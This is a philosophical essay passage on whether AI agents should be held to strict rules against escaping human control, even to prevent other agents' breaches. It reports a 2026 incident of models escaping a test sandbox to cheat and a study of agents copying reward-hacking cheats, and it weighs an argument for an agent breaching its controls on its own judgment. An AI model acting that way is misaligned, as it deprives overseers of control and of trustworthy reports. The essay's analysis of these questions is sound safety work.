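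In the announcement of a new constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants models to apply broad principles in unfamiliar situations instead of "mechanically following specific rules". That should help a model handle situations nobody foresaw. But it is also a reason for concern, because a habit of looking past rules to the principles behind them makes a model more likely to take the fourth step.

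### Whose code?

To know what the ideal code forbids, the agent has to know whether everyone shares one code or AI agents have their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rule consequentialists usually choose rules for a whole society, but Dale Miller and Kahn have discussed versions in which rules can differ between small groups or even individuals.

One argument for a single code is that Michigan and Mississippi should have had the same one in the 1960s. If the effort of changing people's existing beliefs counted against a new code, a racist society might escape the demands of a non-racist code. This is a good reason not to adjust a code to people's prejudices, but it doesn't justify ignoring that developers can copy an AI agent thousands of times or test it on cases that no person will ever meet.

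A single code could also recognise these differences by giving AI agents special duties, as it can for doctors and parents. The choice between one code and two therefore need not affect what an AI agent may do. A more important question is whether Hooker's exclusion of future people who can learn codes more easily also excludes AI agents. If it does, they might have to live by rules chosen for beings who learn slowly and often misjudge their own case.

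The agent could then ask why other beings' mistakes should determine what it should do, much as the sixth person did in the society with the moral injection. A separate code for AI agents would at least be based on facts about those agents, including how people respond to them.

But a code could become too specific. Act consequentialism already recommends that each individual make decisions in whatever way would be best for that individual. A code for one agent on one afternoon would hardly differ from telling the agent to do whatever is best. A code for one *model* does not have this problem, because a developer trains the model once and can then run a great many copies, so even the narrowest code the developer could sensibly teach would apply to a large population of copies.

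A code for AI agents therefore seems reasonable, as long as we count its effects on everyone when we evaluate it. Such a code would not necessarily be more permissive than the one for people.

### Do the reasons for strict rules apply to an AI?

The case for strict rules among people rested on ignorance, bias, lost trust and the effort of teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that gathering the information for a calculation may take more effort than the decision is worth. Each of these reasons applies differently to an AI.

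A model may know very little about its own situation, even if it knows far more about medicine or law than any person. OpenAI points out that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full circumstances or what other safeguards exist. In the example, another safeguard might be about to stop the five agents anyway.

Ordinary ignorance of this kind is not enough to rule out an exception. Even if another safeguard would have worked half the time, an agent that was usually right about everything else could still be right overall more often than the one time in five needed to break even.

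Invented scenarios are a greater danger. Someone who wants to trick a person into a terrible act usually has to stage false evidence in the world, but to trick an AI they may only have to write it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an agent meets 100 false minimising cases for every real one. If it recognises the real case and detects 95 of the false ones, it will use the exception six times and be right once, which is too seldom if being right prevents only five breaches. If it detects 99 of the false cases, it will be right half the time, and the exception may be worth having.

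Better judgement therefore favours the exception, but the people who invent stories to deceive the AI can improve too. They can also choose how many victims a story has. Under the break-even formula, more mistakes are acceptable as the stakes rise, provided that accuracy stays the same. But inventing a million victims is as easy as inventing five, and a deceiver who knows that the code has a threshold will invent enough to pass it. Even a prevent-disaster rule could therefore do more harm in a code for AI agents than in a code for people.

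The time it takes to calculate outcomes is a much weaker reason for an AI to follow rules, because an AI can compare many possible outcomes in seconds. But somebody may still have to check the comparison. An operator can see fairly easily whether an agent has bypassed its controls, but it is much harder to check whether the agent was right that five other agents would otherwise have bypassed theirs. OpenAI makes a related argument for specific policies, which is that they make a model's responses to similar requests more consistent and its behaviour easier for users and researchers to understand.

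An AI has no savings to protect or children to favour, so it lacks some common sources of human bias, but training can introduce others. A model that has learned to finish its tasks may be too ready to believe that an exception applies when a rule prevents it from finishing one. This bias should matter less in a pure minimising case, where the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule, than in the many cases that an agent could mistake for one.

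Copies of the same model given the same evidence may well misjudge a minimising case in the same way, whereas two people who misjudge one will often do so for different reasons. Shared mistakes don't always affect a code's expected value, though they seem an obvious objection to letting the copies use an exception.

Suppose 1,000 copies each face what looks like a minimising case, and each commits one breach to prevent five. Each has a one in four chance of being right about its case. If their mistakes are independent, about 250 copies will be right, so the 1,000 copies will commit 1,000 breaches and prevent about 1,250. If all the copies are right or wrong together, there is a one in four chance that they will prevent 5,000 breaches and a three in four chance that they will prevent none, though the average is still 1,250.

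Shared mistakes make the exception worse if the harm grows faster than the number of breaches. Harm from breaches of human control could plausibly grow this way, because operators who could deal with one escaped agent might be unable to deal with a thousand at once. Shared weaknesses also help deceivers, because a false story that convinces one copy will probably convince others. Deceivers therefore have good reason to work hard at finding such a story.

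*Trust.* Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether trust would survive among people who tried to do the most good in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi among those who argued it would break down, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who argued it would not. A single exception need not frighten people as much as a general policy of calculating what would do the most good. But the operators in the example need to know that their controls work, and an agent that will bypass those controls whenever it sees a good enough reason gives the operators less assurance than one that won't.

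A recent incident makes that assurance more valuable. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026), two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. These models were not trying to prevent other breaches, but an operator who discovers such a breakout may have no quick way to tell whether a model is cheating or has an excellent reason for what it did.

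A developer does not have to teach a rule separately to every copy of a model, so adding one more exception should take very little extra effort per agent. Nobody will run thousands of trials to see how often people misjudge minimising cases, but developers can test a model on invented cases before releasing it. The results could replace some of the guesswork about how often agents would judge correctly. OpenAI already publishes a set of test scenarios for its framework, but warns that training can never cover every situation that arises in use. A good record on test cases would also be weaker evidence of how the model would handle stories designed later to deceive it.

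The case for holding AI agents to the strict rule is that they can be deceived, that many copies could do harm at once, and that other people need to be able to rely on them. It does not depend on the agents being stupid or selfish. Greater intelligence helps protect them against deception but does much less to address the other two concerns.

### What other agents learn from a breach

A breach can also do harm by example, because other agents may see that an agent got round its controls without seeing why, even if it had an excellent reason. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to test whether AI agents copy one another's cheating, using 20,111 agents based on six frontier models.

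Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. The agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. It could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

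Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the overall figures reflect that model more than AI agents in general.

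The label made a big difference. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat. When agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68 per cent still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the reviewed cheats also cheated.

This matters for the choice between a strict rule and one with an exception. Under the strict rule, an agent that breaches its controls to stop five others has done wrong, and the record can show this. The exception would make the same breach permissible, so an honest record would have to mark it as accepted. If agents treat acceptance as permission, as Vaid suggests, the breach would then be marked in the way that encouraged the most copying.

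Agents also cheated with little encouragement. A single agent that saw no examples of cheating cheated in 30 of 68 cases after it read one sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases. The sentence did not withdraw the rule against cheating. Similar agents could plausibly stretch an exception that did permit some breaches.

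Vaid also followed the spread of cheating through 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label marked any code as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

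As a rough calculation, suppose that one breach prevents five others, but that six agents see it and each becomes 42 percentage points more likely to commit a breach. We should then expect copying to produce about two and a half more breaches, which reduces the net saving from four breaches to about one and a half. If the new breaches have witnesses of their own, even that saving may disappear. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of a single example, because some agents in the study had several cheating neighbours.

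But the agents in the study cheated to pass programming tests, and none of them had to choose between committing one breach and allowing several. Vaid also considers that they may have copied a cheat because it showed them a method that worked. An agent that already knows how to get round its controls would not need an example to show it how.

The effect had limits even within these tasks. In one experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

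The study supports the fairly modest conclusion that some AI agents copy breaches readily enough that a code for them should take into account the effect of bad examples, and of good acts that look like bad examples. The size of that effect in minimising cases is a separate question, and it would probably vary between models. None of this makes the breach in the original example any worse, because nobody will ever see it.

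### Limits on acts or outcomes to promote?

A developer could give a model the aim of reducing breaches by all AI agents, or forbid it to commit breaches itself. The first instruction would require the agent in the example to bypass its controls, which the second would forbid. According to published accounts, three companies' codes mostly use the second kind of instruction for their firmest rules.

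OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models should instead follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and they should do so even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. The hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, are "mostly prohibitive". They prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the chain of command.

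This is close to Susan Wolf's idea that people can take part in a practice without making its purpose their own. OpenAI has a purpose in writing the rules, and the model has to follow them. OpenAI's main reason differs from Hooker's, however. The company says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and does not want to settle moral questions for everyone by training models to obey only the instructions that OpenAI thinks are good for society. That reason would still apply if models made no mistakes. It is most convincing where people reasonably disagree about values, and less so in the example, where everyone may agree that one breach is better than five.

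Anthropic uses the term "hard constraints" for certain high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. Fortune (2026) gives the example that Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. As worded, this constraint limits what Claude does but doesn't require it to minimise the number of such attacks, which might mean helping with one to prevent five.

Anthropic's reasons for such firm rules would appeal to a rule consequentialist. Firm rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, more transparent and easier to test. The company also concedes that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly. A real minimising case might well be such a situation, and accepting a worse result there would be part of having a rule that people can rely on.

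Taken literally, "never" also rules out a threshold like the one Hooker's prevent-disaster rule creates. Having no threshold would be hard to defend for a person when a million lives were at stake, but there is a serious argument for it in an AI's case, because someone could easily invent the million victims. The word "meaningful" also reduces the problem that absolute bans have with very small risks.

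Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page code will guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. According to Hürriyet Daily News, its central idea is that AI systems should stay firmly under human control and not act on their own.

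Human control could be a goal that each model should promote or a limit on what each model may do. If it is a goal, the agent in the example has a reason to escape control briefly so that five others stay under it. If it is a limit, the agent must stay under control itself. The second reading fits much better with the idea that systems should not act on their own, since an agent that escapes to preserve human control has acted on its own.

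Even a limit on a model's own acts is ambiguous when many copies of the model are running at once, as may happen with Claude, because "its own acts" could mean the acts of one copy or of all of them. If five copies are about to commit breaches and a sixth could prevent them by committing one itself, the sixth might regard all six possible breaches as its own. A rule to minimise its own breaches would then favour committing one to prevent five.

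Rule consequentialism can avoid this puzzle about identity, just as it avoided the puzzle of the repentant bomber. The ideal code can forbid each running copy from committing a breach at any moment, without settling whether the copies are one agent or many. A developer has good reason to prefer that version, because otherwise an agent could justify a breach by citing what its copies were about to do, a claim its operators might find very hard to check.

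### What if the agent is certain?

An agent in a real case would rarely be certain that only a breach could stop the others. It could usually warn somebody, and warnings can work. In one of Vaid's experiments, a record without acceptance labels contained a single cheater. Without a warning from an honest agent, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, warnings were much less effective when the record marked a cheat as accepted. Despite a warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated in that condition, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

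The agent might also conclude that its developers made a mistake and that the ideal code would include the exception. Rule consequentialism judges acts by the ideal code, which may differ from the code the developers wrote. A clever agent could therefore accept that rules determine what is right and still justify breaking the rule it was given.

But the ideal code for AI agents would need a rule about such disagreements. That rule would have to account for agents being wrong about the ideal code, and for people giving them persuasive arguments for exceptions. A sensible rule would normally require an agent to report its disagreement and keep following its existing rule, at least when that rule only prohibited something. OpenAI wants changes to its framework to be explicit so that people can debate them, which they can't do when an agent adopts an exception in private.

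In the original example, the agent *is* certain, and no warning would help. If the best code for AI agents contains the strict rule, a rule consequentialist agent should still refuse to break it, though an agent that accepts the rule only for its results should not refuse.

The results-only agent cannot find a reason to refuse in this case by thinking about its copies. Any copy with the same evidence will reason in the same way, including copies that someone has deceived. But if a deceived copy could have the same evidence, the agent cannot be certain that its own case is real. And if its evidence is better than theirs, it can break the rule without endorsing what they do. Thinking about copies is still a good reason for caution in almost every case an AI will actually meet.

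A developer who wants the agent to refuse even here therefore has to give it some other reason to keep the rule. An aversion to escaping human control might be enough if the agent never asks what justifies that aversion. An agent that does ask will need to believe that it owes it to its operators to obey the rule, or that acting defensibly matters more than preventing the other five breaches, and knowing the rule's purpose will not give it either belief.
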